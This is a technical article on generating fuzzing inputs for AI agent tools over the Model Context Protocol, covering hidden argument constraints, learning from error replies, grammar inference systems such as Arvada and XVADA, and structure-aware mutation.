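# Generating test inputs for AI tool calls and agent protocols without a formal specification

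## What a tool call is and what its description leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions, such as querying a database, sending an email, or editing a file. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, and other software executes the request. The tools are ordinary programs with ordinary bugs. Fuzzing is a well-established way to look for such bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures.

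A tool's published description rarely contains every rule about what the tool accepts, which makes the tool harder to fuzz. The description normally gives the name and type of each argument but omits many of the rules that decide whether a call goes through and what the call may do afterwards. If a tester works from the description alone, the tool may reject every test call.

### One call, from request to result

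Take an invented tool, `book_room`, which reserves meeting rooms in an office. A user asks for B-204 from 3 to 5 November, for the budget workshop. Between that sentence and the tool stand the model and an orchestrator, the software that passes tool descriptions to the model and carries out the calls the model writes. The orchestrator sends the model the user's sentence together with a description of every tool on offer. The entry for `book_room` might look like this:

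```json
{
  "name": "book_room",
  "description": "Reserve a meeting room",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "room":  { "type": "string" },
      "start": { "type": "string" },
      "end":   { "type": "string" },
      "note":  { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["room", "start", "end", "note"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a text format programs use to exchange named values. The input schema, under `inputSchema`, is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types, sometimes with their ranges or permitted values. This one lists four required strings and specifies nothing else about them.

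The model matches the user's words to the four arguments and writes a call. The orchestrator recognises the call in the model's output, wraps it in a message and sends it to the server that hosts the tool:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_room",
    "arguments": {
      "room": "B-204",
      "start": "2026-11-03",
      "end": "2026-11-05",
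      "note": "Budget workshop"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the booking code and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "B-204 reserved" }],
    "isError": false
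  }
}
```

The orchestrator passes the text of the result back to the model, which then answers the user or, in a longer task, writes another call. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study of fuzzing applied to tool code, points out that text from a web page or another tool's output can become an argument in this way. A tool may therefore receive values from people neither the user nor the tool's programmer had in mind.

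### The Model Context Protocol

The messages above follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI applications discover and call tools offered by servers. In announcing the protocol's latest revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Downloads include automated installs, so they are a poor guide to the number of live servers, but the protocol is clearly common enough that a tester of agent tools will need it.

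MCP messages use JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for calling a procedure in another program. A request contains an identifier, a method name and parameters. The response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error. A client lists the available tools with the method `tools/list`, which returns entries like the one for `book_room`. It calls a tool with `tools/call`.

A failed call can come back in two forms. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a protocol error reports a fault in the request itself, such as an unknown tool name or a message that breaks the `tools/call` format, and it arrives in JSON-RPC's `error` field with a numeric code. Failures inside a well-formed call, from a date in the wrong format to a breakdown in some outside service, belong in an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. If the user's booking ended before it started, the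 reply would look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "end must be later than start" }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The `resultType` is still "complete", although the tool reserved nothing. A test program that logged every complete result as a success would count this refusal as an accepted call.

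The protocol's designers divided errors this way to help models recover. An adopted proposal, the Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, explains that a model can correct its arguments and try again without human help if it can read why they failed. The SDK documentation, in the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error as something the model never sees. The specification, however, allows clients to pass protocol errors on to the model, with a warning that recovery is less likely. A tester who connects to the server directly sees both kinds of error, which roughly indicate how far an input got.

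A server can request more input, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, instead of accepting or refusing a call. It returns the `resultType` "input_required" along with its questions, and the client then repeats the original call under a new identifier with the answers attached. An automated tester that cannot supply answers cannot proceed with the call.

The Model Context Protocol versioning page lists the 28 July 2026 revision as current. A roadmap that the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers updated on 16 November moves the target for the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision removed the `initialize` exchange that opened a session and the identifier that could link later messages over HTTP. Each request now has to carry its own protocol version and client capabilities in the `_meta`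 field shown above, and servers must reject a request that lacks either. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also forbids servers to rely on earlier requests for context.

Even the sample `tools/call` in the official release announcement has neither item in its `_meta` field, presumably to save space. A tester who copied it as a starting point would get refusals from any server that followed the rule. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, programs built on version 2 of the TypeScript SDK also keep using the 2025-era protocol until their developers opt in to the new one. Testers will encounter both versions for some time, and published research such as *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the older handshake.

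### What "without a formal specification" means

MCP has a formal specification for its messages. The maintainers publish a schema in TypeScript, which they treat as the source of truth, and generate from it a version in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing JSON data. A program can therefore check whether a message is a well-formed `tools/call`. Each tool adds its own input schema. But there is no machine-readable statement of everything that makes a set of arguments acceptable, or of what the tool may do with them.

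Hidden constraints are rules that the target enforces or relies on but that are missing from its input schema. Some appear in the tool's prose description, others only in its code.

- **Meaning.** One of the specification's sample tools takes a `region` and a `query`, both strings. The first has to name a real data-centre region and the second has to be a database query, and nothing in their types separates them.
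- **Format.** A sample weather tool declares `location` as a string and adds the words "City name or zip code". A language model can make use of those words, while a schema validator ignores them.
- **Relations between fields.** The end of a booking has to come after its start.
- **State.** A sample shopping tool takes a `basket_id` that an earlier call must have created and that may since have expired. Time counts as state too: one sample error turns down a departure date because it is not in the future, so an input that worked last week can fail today.
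- **Permitted effects.** Ananto and colleagues give the case of a tool whose description promises access to files within a workspace. Its `path` argument is a plain string, and a path that climbs out of the workspace to the system's password file may work perfectly well. A server can attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but MCP tells clients to distrust them unless they trust the server.

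For `book_room`, the hidden constraints are these:

- `room` is a letter from A to C, a hyphen and three digits;
- `start` and `end` are dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD;
- `end` is later than `start`;
- `note` has at most 100 characters.

A more careful author could have declared some of these rules in the schema. Since the July revision, an input schema may use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, so a `pattern` could fix the form of the room and a `maxLength` could limit the size of the note. A `format` keyword could label the dates, though validators for that edition treat it as a comment by default and need not enforce it. JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing the values of two fields, so the rule about the order of the dates would have to stay in prose or code. The schema shown above also accepts a fifth argument with any name, because its author did not forbid extra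 arguments.

Declared rules can also go unenforced. Sun and colleagues found that the official SDKs accept some values that the protocol's own schema forbids. A tester should therefore expect servers to ignore some declared rules as well as enforce undeclared ones.

Ananto and colleagues drew their test subjects from MCPCorpus, a dataset of MCP projects, and found that only 55 of its 13,875 records (0.4%) carried a tool schema that a program could parse. They extracted the metadata from the projects' source code themselves and obtained 24,194 tools from 1,404 repositories. The 0.4% figure cannot apply to live servers in general, because MCP requires an input schema in every tool definition and a server that offers tools must list them on request. Those schemas still tend to give little detail. Ananto and colleagues report that tool arguments mostly have primitive types, such as string or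 integer.

### The checks a call has to pass

A generated input must pass several checks before it reaches the code that carries out the tool call. An input that passes them all is called an accepted input.

| Check | An input that stops there | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | JSON with a missing bracket; a request with no protocol version | Protocol error |
| Schema | `room` given as the number 204 | Result with `isError` true |
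| Hidden constraints | `room` given as "204"; `end` before `start` | Result with `isError` true |
| Credentials and state | No access token; an expired `basket_id` | HTTP refusal for the token; result with `isError` true for the identifier |
| The tool's own logic | None: the tool has accepted the input | Ordinary result, or `isError` true if the work itself fails |

When a call is sent over HTTP, the method and tool name now appear in both the message headers and the body, and the server must check that they match as part of parsing. A fuzzer that changes the tool name only in the body will trigger a mismatch error without testing either tool. When a call fails the schema check, a server written before the change in error reporting may still return a protocol error, so a tester can't tell from the form of a reply which check produced it.

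Real tools don't always follow the order in the table. For example, an HTTP server may reject a caller without a token before it reads the body. Many tools also have no separate stage for hidden constraints. The function that does the work checks them as it runs, sometimes after it has already changed something. In those tools, the line between a hidden constraint and the tool's own logic is partly a matter of judgement. The distinction is still worth keeping because inputs that fail the schema check never reach the booking code, so even a thousand of them would test only the schema validator.

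The need for credentials and outside services prevents much testing. Ananto and colleagues could install 482 repositories and get a list of tools from each, but only 273 returned a successful result for even one call. They attribute the failures to servers that needed credentials or a backend service, or that crashed at start-up. Better-chosen arguments would have prevented few of these failures. Credentials can also limit which tools a tester sees, since a server may list only those the caller has permission to use.

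### The vocabulary of fuzzing

Barton Miller and his colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018), a survey of the field, defines fuzzing more broadly as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the program's expected inputs. These inputs need not be chosen at random.

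Pure randomness does badly against `book_room`. Three letters and three digits give 3 × 10³ = 3,000 valid rooms. The number of five-byte strings is 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, so the chance that a random one is a valid room is

3,000 / 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 1 / 370,000,000.

At a thousand calls a second, the fuzzer would take more than four days on average to find its first valid room, even if it already knew that the string has five bytes and had the other three arguments right. Restricting the generator to the 95 printable ASCII characters improves the odds to about one in 2.6 million. The other constraints vary widely in difficulty. A random string is even less likely to be a date than a room, but two well-formed dates picked at random are in the right order about half the time, and any short note is valid.

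A single working example changes these odds. A seed is a starting input, usually well formed, from which a fuzzer derives others. A mutation operator is a rule that changes an existing input into a new one. If the seed is "B-204" and the operator is "replace one byte", there are 5 × 255 = 1,275 possible results. Of these, 29 are valid rooms, or about one in 44. Two of them have a different letter and 27 have a different digit.

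A fuzzer runs this process in a loop. It picks a seed from its pool, produces new inputs, runs the target on them, evaluates the results and updates the pool. Many fuzzers decide which inputs to keep using coverage, a measure of how much of the target's code or behaviour the tests have exercised. If a mutated booking makes the tool execute a line that no earlier input reached, a coverage-guided fuzzer saves that booking as a new seed.

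Only a tester who can see inside the target can measure coverage. A black-box tester sees only inputs and responses, as does anyone testing a remote MCP server that belongs to someone else. Black-box testers may still use the published input schema, since it describes the input and reveals nothing about the program's internals. Grey-box testing adds light measurements taken while the program runs, usually coverage, and in practice requires running the server on one's own machine. White-box testing analyses the code itself, often to work out which input conditions lead down which path. Manès and colleagues note that white-box testing typically takes far more computing time per test than black-box fuzzing, and that specialists don't always agree on the boundaries between the categories.

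A fuzzer needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an observed behaviour is a failure, however much of the program's internals it can observe. Manès and colleagues call it a bug oracle and tie it to violations of a security policy. Early fuzzers checked only whether the program crashed. Crashes are easy to detect, but they are often the wrong thing to look for in tools. If `book_room` did not compare its two dates, it could record a booking that ends before it starts and return a confirmation, and a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would count that run as a success.

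## Learning which inputs are accepted from the target's rejections

A tester without a working call to mutate must first find an accepted input, and blind guessing takes about 370 million tries for a room name alone. But the target replies to every failed guess, often with more than a bare refusal. How fast the tester can learn from these replies depends mostly on whether they show where the input went wrong.

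### Building an input one symbol at a time

*Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (Gopinath, Bendrissou and colleagues, 2020) presents bFuzzer, a black-box fuzzer that needs neither a format description nor a sample input, but does need a target that distinguishes three kinds of input. A *valid* input is complete and acceptable. An *incomplete* input has no mistake but stops too early. An *incorrect* input has a mistake that no continuation could repair.

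bFuzzer starts from the empty string and adds one symbol. If the answer is "incorrect", it swaps that symbol for one it has not yet tried in that place. If the answer is "incomplete", it keeps the symbol and adds another. It stops at "valid", and a fresh run with other random choices will usually produce a different input.

Suppose `book_room` checked its `room` argument this way. The fuzzer might try "7", "q" and "%", get "incorrect" each time, then try "B" and get "incomplete". It keeps the "B", fails with "B7" and "Bx", and eventually reaches "B-". Once it has added three digits, the check returns "valid".

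The cost is easy to work out. Let A be the alphabet, |A| the number of symbols in it and L the length of the input. Filling one position takes at most |A| trials, and the fuzzer never has to reopen a position it has filled, because "incomplete" guarantees that some continuation works. The total is therefore at most

|A| × L.

Gopinath and colleagues compare bFuzzer's method to opening a number lock one position at a time. A blind guesser has to get every position right in the same guess, out of |A|^L possible strings. For a five-byte room name, bFuzzer needs at most 256 × 5 = 1,280 trials, while a blind guesser needs an average of 370 million, nearly 300,000 times as many. bFuzzer will usually finish well before trial 1,280, after about 263 trials on average, since any of three letters will do in the first position and any of ten digits in each of the last three.

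Real parsers complicate this because many read several symbols before checking any. In one of the paper's examples, a JPEG reader takes in two bytes and then compares the pair with a list of known markers. It reports "incomplete" after any first byte, but if that byte was bad, it reports "incorrect" for every possible second byte. When bFuzzer runs out of symbols to try at a position, it backtracks by changing the previous symbol and trying again, and it goes back further if that fails too.

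Backtracking can take many trials. Two bytes that the target checks together may take 256² = 65,536 trials, where two bytes checked separately would take 512. In general, a block of C symbols may take |A|^C. The loss in efficiency can be linear in the size of the block, as Gopinath and colleagues describe it, only if the target reports exactly which byte was wrong after reading the block. Keywords cause the same problem. A parser that reads a whole word before comparing it with `while` doesn't indicate that `whil` is a correct prefix. For two of their test programs, the team therefore added a trie, a tree that stores the known words letter by letter, so that the program could report the first wrong letter.

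### How bFuzzer compares with a white-box rival

bFuzzer is a black-box version of an earlier tool, pFuzzer, which Björn Mathis and colleagues published in 2019. pFuzzer runs a specially instrumented copy of the program and records every value with which the parser compares an input character. If the parser compared the last character with "(" and "[", pFuzzer tries those two and skips the rest of the alphabet. It also prefers inputs that reach new branches of the code, a branch being one of the ways execution can go at a decision point.

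Gopinath and colleagues ran both tools for an hour on the five programs from the original pFuzzer study. They used 100 printable characters as the alphabet and capped bFuzzer's inputs at 1,000 bytes.

| Input language | Unique valid inputs, pFuzzer | Unique valid inputs, bFuzzer | Branch coverage, pFuzzer | Branch coverage, bFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INI (configuration files) | 6 | 3,869 | 56.1% | 59.8% |
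| CSV (tables as text) | 9 | 132,514 | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| JSON | 13 | 2,222 | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| TinyC (a subset of C) | 3 | 8,061 | 56.3% | 63.6% |
| mJS (a subset of JavaScript) | 8 | 32,052 | 10.0% | 23.4% |

bFuzzer covered more branches on four programs and tied on CSV, where any string is valid and there is nothing to learn. It seems odd that the tool with less information should win. The likely reason is speed: pFuzzer's instrumentation slows every run, and bFuzzer makes up for its ignorance with volume. Gopinath and colleagues don't claim that black-box search is better in principle, and they expect that a well-engineered pFuzzer would be far faster than bFuzzer. The original pFuzzer study also ran for 48 hours, not one.

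More importantly for tool testing, bFuzzer's developers had to modify all five programs before bFuzzer could use them. The changes ranged from 1 line (CSV) to 61 (JSON), plus a shared 53-line file for the trie. The paper argues that most parsers already report errors precisely enough, but none of the five did so in the form bFuzzer needs. A team testing its own server can make similar changes, but a team testing someone else's can use only the errors the server already returns.

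### What a tool's error messages reveal

Many tool errors don't include the position of the invalid input. A tool that checks a room name will probably match the whole string against a pattern or look it up in a table of rooms, so "B", "B-20" and "%%%%%" all get the same reply, "invalid room". Because the tool checks the entire string as one block, C equals L, and bFuzzer has to guess blindly again.

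Errors that name the offending field are still worth a lot. Here is how an obliging version of `book_room` might respond to a tester who had never seen its schema (the replies are invented):

| Arguments sent | Reply | What the tester can infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "missing: room, start, end, note" | Four names, all required |
| `room` is the number 204 | "room: expected string" | The type |
| `start` is "tomorrow" | "start: expected YYYY-MM-DD" | The format |
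| `room` is "Z-204" | "room: must begin with A, B or C" | The permitted values |
| `end` is earlier than `start` | "end must be later than start" | A relation between two fields |
| `note` has 128 characters | "note: too long" | A limit somewhere below 128 |

A program can pick out the common phrasings in such replies with fixed patterns, or pass the message to a language model.

Even a short error like "room: invalid" saves many calls, for the same reason that a position does. Suppose each of the four fields has 100 candidate values, only one of which the tool accepts. If the error names the invalid field, the tester can settle the fields one at a time in at most 4 × 100 = 400 calls, but if it just says "bad request", the tester has to find the one accepted combination among 100⁴ = 100 million.

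A tester can find a size limit from an even weaker signal, which is whether the tool accepts or rejects each call. To find the longest permitted note, the tester can double its length until the tool refuses (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128), then keep halving the gap between the longest accepted note and the shortest rejected one. Eight calls for the doubling and six for the halving show that the limit is exactly 100 characters. This works because every note shorter than an accepted one is also acceptable. The method doesn't work for room names because they have no such ordering.

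Rejections don't reveal everything about a tool's inputs. A missing required argument causes an error, but a missing optional one doesn't, so a tester without a schema may never learn that it exists. If the tool rejects unknown names, the tester can try likely ones and see which don't cause an error. If it ignores unknown names, as the `book_room` schema permits, a right guess may look the same as a wrong one. Many validators also stop at the first error, so an error in `room` can hide three others. Every accepted trial also makes a real booking, which may cause the next trial to fail for a new reason, so the tester needs a copy of the tool that they can reset.

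### Reconstructing a grammar from samples

The outer layer of a tool call is JSON. Its grammar is public and any JSON library can write it, so a test generator doesn't need to learn it. The unknown languages are inside the string arguments, which may hold a database query, a search filter, an email template or a file name pattern.

For such an argument, a tester may have a few working examples, perhaps from documentation or logs of past calls. The tester can use grammar inference to try to reconstruct the input language's rules from these examples, checking each guess by whether the target accepts or rejects inputs. Researchers in this field call the source of these accept-or-reject results an oracle, which is separate from the test oracle that recognises failures.

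The usual goal is to learn a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a named part with a sequence of symbols and named parts. Because a rule can refer to the part it defines, a short grammar can describe unlimited nesting.

Arvada, which Neil Kulkarni, Caroline Lemieux and Koushik Sen published in 2021, introduced a method that most of its successors have kept. It treats each sample as a flat sequence of symbols and then repeats two operations. *Bubbling* groups consecutive symbols under a new node, on the guess that they form a unit. *Merging* swaps that unit with another in both directions, and if the target accepts the resulting strings, Arvada treats the two units as alternatives within one rule.

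Take an invented search tool with a `filter` argument that combines tags. The tester has two working samples, `x` and `(x&y)`. One possible run goes like this:

1. Arvada tests whether `x` and `y` can trade places. The swaps produce `y`, `(y&y)` and `(x&x)`, and the tool accepts all three. Call the merged unit T, which can now be `x` or `y`.
2. It bubbles `x&y`. A single tag in that position gives `(x)`, and the pair in the position of a single tag gives `x&y` and `(x&y&y)`. The tool accepts these too, so T can also be two Ts with `&` between them.
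3. It bubbles the whole parenthesised expression and puts it where a tag stood, which gives strings such as `((x))` and `(x)&y`. Both work, so T can also be a T in parentheses.

The resulting grammar is

```text
T → x | y | T & T | ( T )
```

where the vertical bars separate alternatives. From two samples with six symbols between them, it generates endlessly many filters, including `((x&y)&x)&y`. Bad guesses fail along the way. If Arvada had bubbled `x&` and put it in the place of the lone `x`, the tool would have received `x&` with nothing after it and refused.

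A merge can pass every test and still be wrong. Arvada checks a merge on at most 50 generated strings, according to *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (Arefin, Arefin and colleagues, 2026). *Incremental Context-free Grammar Inference in Black Box Settings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from TinyC. Given the samples `a+3;` and `3<3;`, Arvada merges `+` and `<` because swapping them gives `a<3;` and `3+3;`, which are both valid. But TinyC allows `a+a+a;` and forbids `a<a<a;`. Each sample has only one operator, so no simple swap exposes the difference.

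The check for whether the target accepted an input can itself be wrong. Li and colleagues dropped Node.js, which runs JavaScript, from the set of languages used in earlier studies because the check for valid programs was faulty. It looked for the word "SyntaxError" in the output, so it counted the nonsense program `()=}` as valid, since that program produces a "ReferenceError" instead.

A tester of tools can easily make the opposite mistake and treat a failed call as a rejected input. If a database tool receives a grammatical query about a table that doesn't exist, it will return a result with `isError` set to true. If the tester counts that result as a rejection, the learner will wrongly infer that the grammar forbids the query.

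### Precision and recall

Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, note that no method can guarantee to recover a language exactly from samples and yes-or-no answers, so the quality of the approximation has to be measured. They use two probabilities:

- *Precision* is the probability that the target accepts a string drawn at random from the learned grammar.
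- *Recall* is the probability that the learned grammar accepts a string drawn at random from the target's real language.

High precision or high recall is easy to achieve alone. A grammar that produces only the original sample has perfect precision but usually very low recall, while a grammar that allows every string has perfect recall but usually very low precision. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, 2pr / (p + r), where p is precision and r is recall. It is low if either is low.

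Low precision makes a fuzzer waste calls on inputs that the target rejects, which the tester will notice. Low recall is harder to detect because the fuzzer never tries whole regions of the language, and the test run doesn't show that they were missed.

Estimates of precision and recall depend on how the strings are sampled. Arefin, Rahman and Csallner (2025), in *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars*, define both as ratios of the sizes of sets of strings, but these ratios are undefined for infinite languages, which include most interesting ones. In practice, researchers estimate precision by generating about a thousand strings from the learned grammar and counting how many the target accepts. They estimate recall by counting how many strings in a set of valid test strings the grammar can parse. Shallow strings are easier to get right than deeply nested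 ones, so a study that samples shallow strings will get higher scores.

### From GLADE to XVADA

Bastani and colleagues built GLADE, which predates Arvada and works in two phases. In one of their examples, the only sample is `<a>hi</a>`, from a small language that resembles XML. GLADE first looks for parts that can repeat or vary. The target accepts `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`, so GLADE lets the text between the tags occur any number of times. The target rejects a lone `<`, so GLADE leaves the tag in one piece. In the second phase, GLADE tests whether the text between the tags and the whole document are interchangeable. The checks pass, so the learned grammar allows tags inside tags.

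TreeVada, Arvada's direct successor, groups everything between a pair of brackets before it starts guessing, because brackets nearly always mark nesting. Unlike Arvada, it gives the same result on every run. Li and colleagues' tool, Kedavra, looks for a shorter valid string containing each symbol in a sample, then learns from these strings, shortest first.

Kedavra worked very well on the small benchmark languages. On TinyC it reached an F1 score of 1.00, while Arvada averaged 0.60 and TreeVada scored 0.81. On a set of larger samples, its average run took 1,200 seconds, compared with 7,400 for Arvada and 3,400 for TreeVada. But it scored only 0.18 on `curl`, a language of web addresses. Li and colleagues attribute this to their rules for splitting text into words and symbols, which suit programming languages. Many string arguments of tools look more like web addresses than programs, so the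 low `curl` score should matter more to a tester than the perfect scores.

Arefin and colleagues then tested how well such tools handle large languages. Their system, XVADA, extends TreeVada in several ways, two of which address gaps that someone testing AI tools could easily run into.

Some grammar rules can apply only once. Suppose a filter may begin with a single minus sign, so that `-x` is valid and `--x` isn't. Arvada and TreeVada would test whether `-x` can replace `x` everywhere, produce `--x`, and drop that generalization when the target rejects `--x`. XVADA adds a level to the grammar, defining a signed tag as a plain tag with or without a minus sign, so the test passes.

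The second concerns optional parts. If every sample query has a sorting clause, a learner that only swaps parts may never infer that the clause is optional. XVADA deletes pieces of each sample and keeps the shortened versions that the parser accepts.

The team compared four systems on ten small languages and seven larger ones, limiting each run to 48 hours. The fourth system, Crucio, dates from 2026 and shares some authors with Kedavra.

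| System | Average F1, ten small languages | Average F1, seven larger languages |
|---|---|---|
| TreeVada | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Kedavra | 0.85 | No result: crashed on three, ran out of time on four |
| Crucio | 0.07 | No average: finished four, with recall near zero |
| XVADA | 0.88 | 0.47 |

So there is almost nothing to choose between three of the systems on small languages, and on large ones XVADA is far ahead. But its average of 0.47 hides an enormous spread:

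| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid (web templates) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 14 minutes |
| Java | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 3 hours |
| Rust | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 17 hours |
| Lua | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 3 hours |
| C | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 14 hours |
| MySQL (database queries) | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 21 hours |
| C++ | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 40 hours |

The MySQL row is probably the most instructive for agent tools, since database queries are a common kind of string argument. XVADA ran for most of a day on 60 sample queries. The parser accepts 78% of the queries generated from the resulting grammar, but the grammar covers only 12% of the held-out test queries. A tester who needs MySQL queries would do much better with a public grammar. Inference is for languages that have no public grammar, such as the in-house filter syntax of a typical tool, which may be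 closer in size to the small languages than to MySQL.

### Why the published scores disagree

Crucio scored only 0.07, although its creators had reported good results on C, Java and other large languages. Arefin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the Crucio team measured performance. To estimate precision, the team took a valid program, regenerated one fragment and left the rest unchanged, which hides errors in how fragments fit together. Crucio's precision on C was 0.65 by this method, but 0.02 when the grammar had to generate whole programs from scratch. The team also used a narrower version of the grammar to measure precision than to measure recall, which inflates both scores.

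A widely used test dataset has a simpler flaw, which is that many of its strings are duplicates. It comes from a 2022 replication of GLADE and has a thousand strings for each language. In one language, 515 of the thousand are the single character 0, so a grammar that recognises only that string would score 51.5% on recall. In the MySQL set, 287 are empty.

The effect may be visible in the team's own work. In their 2025 paper, Arefin and colleagues reported F1 scores for TreeVada of 0.43 on MySQL, 0.36 on C and 0.16 on Lua, using test strings from earlier studies. In 2026, with newly generated strings and no duplicates, the same tool scored 0.17, 0.04 and 0.06. The sample programs and sampling depth also changed, so the duplicates may not explain the whole drop. F1 scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared.

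The 2025 paper also tested giving a language model one sample program and asking it for the grammar, with no feedback from the parser. The resulting grammars averaged 0.18 on small languages and 0.13 on three large ones. The full system, which used GPT-4o to suggest bubbles and the parser to check them, averaged 0.57 on the large ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would presumably write better grammars unaided, but how much better is an open question. Checking a proposed grammar against the target takes little effort in any case.

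### Reading the grammar out of the code

All of these systems can learn only from their samples, so they will probably never propose a feature that no sample uses. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (Bettscheider and Zeller, 2025) avoids this problem with Stalagmite, a white-box tool that needs no samples because it derives the grammar from the parser's source code.

Stalagmite relies on recursive descent, a common way of writing parsers in which each grammar rule has its own function. For example, the function that reads a list calls the function that reads a value, which may call the list function again. Stalagmite uses symbolic execution, which runs the parser with unknown characters as input and works out which characters would lead down each path through the code. It records which functions were active when the parser consumed each character, and this gives the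 structure of the grammar. Loops and recursion would create too many paths to follow, so Stalagmite follows only a few rounds of each and then generalises to any number.

The first draft of the grammar is often too permissive, so Stalagmite generates inputs from it, runs them through the real parser and tightens the rules that produced the rejected inputs. On TinyC this raised precision from 15.7% to 99.6%, while recall stayed at 100%. After this step, seven of the nine parsers in the study had grammars with precision and recall above 99%. Parson, a JSON parser, reads part of its input backwards, which breaks one of Stalagmite's assumptions, and its grammar reached 87% precision and 81% recall. The grammar for mJS, the largest program, reached 65% precision and 84% recall. Most runs took 5 to 25 hours.

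Reading the code also reveals accepted inputs that nobody would put in a sample. One of the JSON parsers accepts `{true: infinity,}`, which breaks the JSON standard in three places. A learner that starts from well-formed JSON is unlikely to try that string.

Stalagmite in its current form suits few agent tools. It needs a recursive-descent parser in C, C++ or another language that compiles to the same intermediate code, and it handles only syntax, so it cannot capture a rule such as "`end` must be later than `start`". The work of Michael Schröder and Jürgen Cito, which Bettscheider and Zeller cite as the only other static approach they know of, may suit many tools better. It derives grammars from short pieces of Python that break up a string, for example by splitting it at the commas and converting each piece to a number. A lot of tool code handles its string arguments this way.

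### Whether a good sample set makes inference unnecessary

Bettscheider and Zeller question whether learning a grammar from samples is worthwhile. Arvada, TreeVada and Kedavra can produce useful grammars if the samples are numerous and varied enough, but a tester who has such samples could use them for testing directly.

Good grammars need rich samples. Arefin and colleagues reran XVADA with only some of the original samples, chosen at random: five for each small language and ten for each large one. The average F1 score dropped from 0.88 to 0.58 on the small languages and from 0.47 to 0.32 on the large ones.

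The conclusion is less secure, because a grammar can recombine what the samples contain. It can nest a construct from one sample inside a construct from another, ten levels deep, and still produce input that the parser accepts. Bastani and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They compared fuzzing from GLADE's grammars with a naive fuzzer and afl-fuzz, a well-known production tool, and counted only valid inputs. Fuzzing from the grammars newly covered up to six times more lines of code. That is a best case, and counting only valid inputs favours a method designed to produce them, but the result still suggests that the grammar adds something.

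XVADA's results on Liquid suggest the same thing, though the argument has a gap. Liquid is a template language from the e-commerce company Shopify, and Arefin and colleagues used a Python implementation with over a million downloads a month. They started with 50 samples from Shopify's test suite. While XVADA was still learning the grammar, one of its trial strings, which opened a `case` block and never closed it, sent the parser into an endless loop. Anyone able to submit a template could have tied up a server the same way. A fuzzer using the finished grammar then found five more bugs, several in the handling of nested blocks and brackets, and the developers fixed all five.

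A test suite had presumably run many times without exposing these faults, so the samples alone weren't enough. But the team didn't report what the same fuzzer would have found by mutating the 50 samples without a grammar. A missing closing tag caused the endless loop, and a mutation operator that deletes a random piece of a sample could well have produced that error within a few minutes.

Learning the grammar is probably worth the trouble for a deeply nested string argument whose parser runs on the tester's own machine. It is harder to justify for a remote tool, because checking one merge can take 50 calls, or ten seconds at a fifth of a second per call, and a run checks a great many merges. A date or a room name has no nesting for a grammar to capture, and a tester with a working sample can start changing it straight away.

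## Mutating accepted calls without losing acceptance

Take the booking of B-204 from 3 to 5 November, which `book_room` accepts. Written compactly, its arguments fill 81 bytes:

```json
{"room":"B-204","start":"2026-11-03","end":"2026-11-05","note":"Budget workshop"}
```

A tester can use this call as a seed and derive thousands of others from it. The difficulty is changing the call enough that the tool does something new, without causing an earlier check to reject it.

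### Changing bytes and changing fields

A byte-level fuzzer treats the call as a string of bytes, without distinguishing its fields. Manès and colleagues list the usual operators: flipping bits, adding a small number to a few bytes read as an integer, inserting, deleting or shuffling blocks, and pasting in a value such as 0 or -1 from a dictionary.

If the fuzzer replaces one byte of the 81-byte seed with a different printable character, it can produce 81 × 94 = 7,614 mutants. Punctuation and field names take up 41 of the 81 bytes, and changing any of them either breaks the JSON or leaves a required field missing. If the tool enforces only its four hidden constraints, it accepts 1,460 of the mutants, or 19%. Of those, 1,382 change only the note, and the other 78, about 1% of all mutants, change the room or a date.

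Structure-aware mutation avoids most of this waste. The fuzzer parses the JSON into a tree of fields and values, changes the tree, and writes it back out as JSON, so every result is well formed. It can also change the dates instead of the note.

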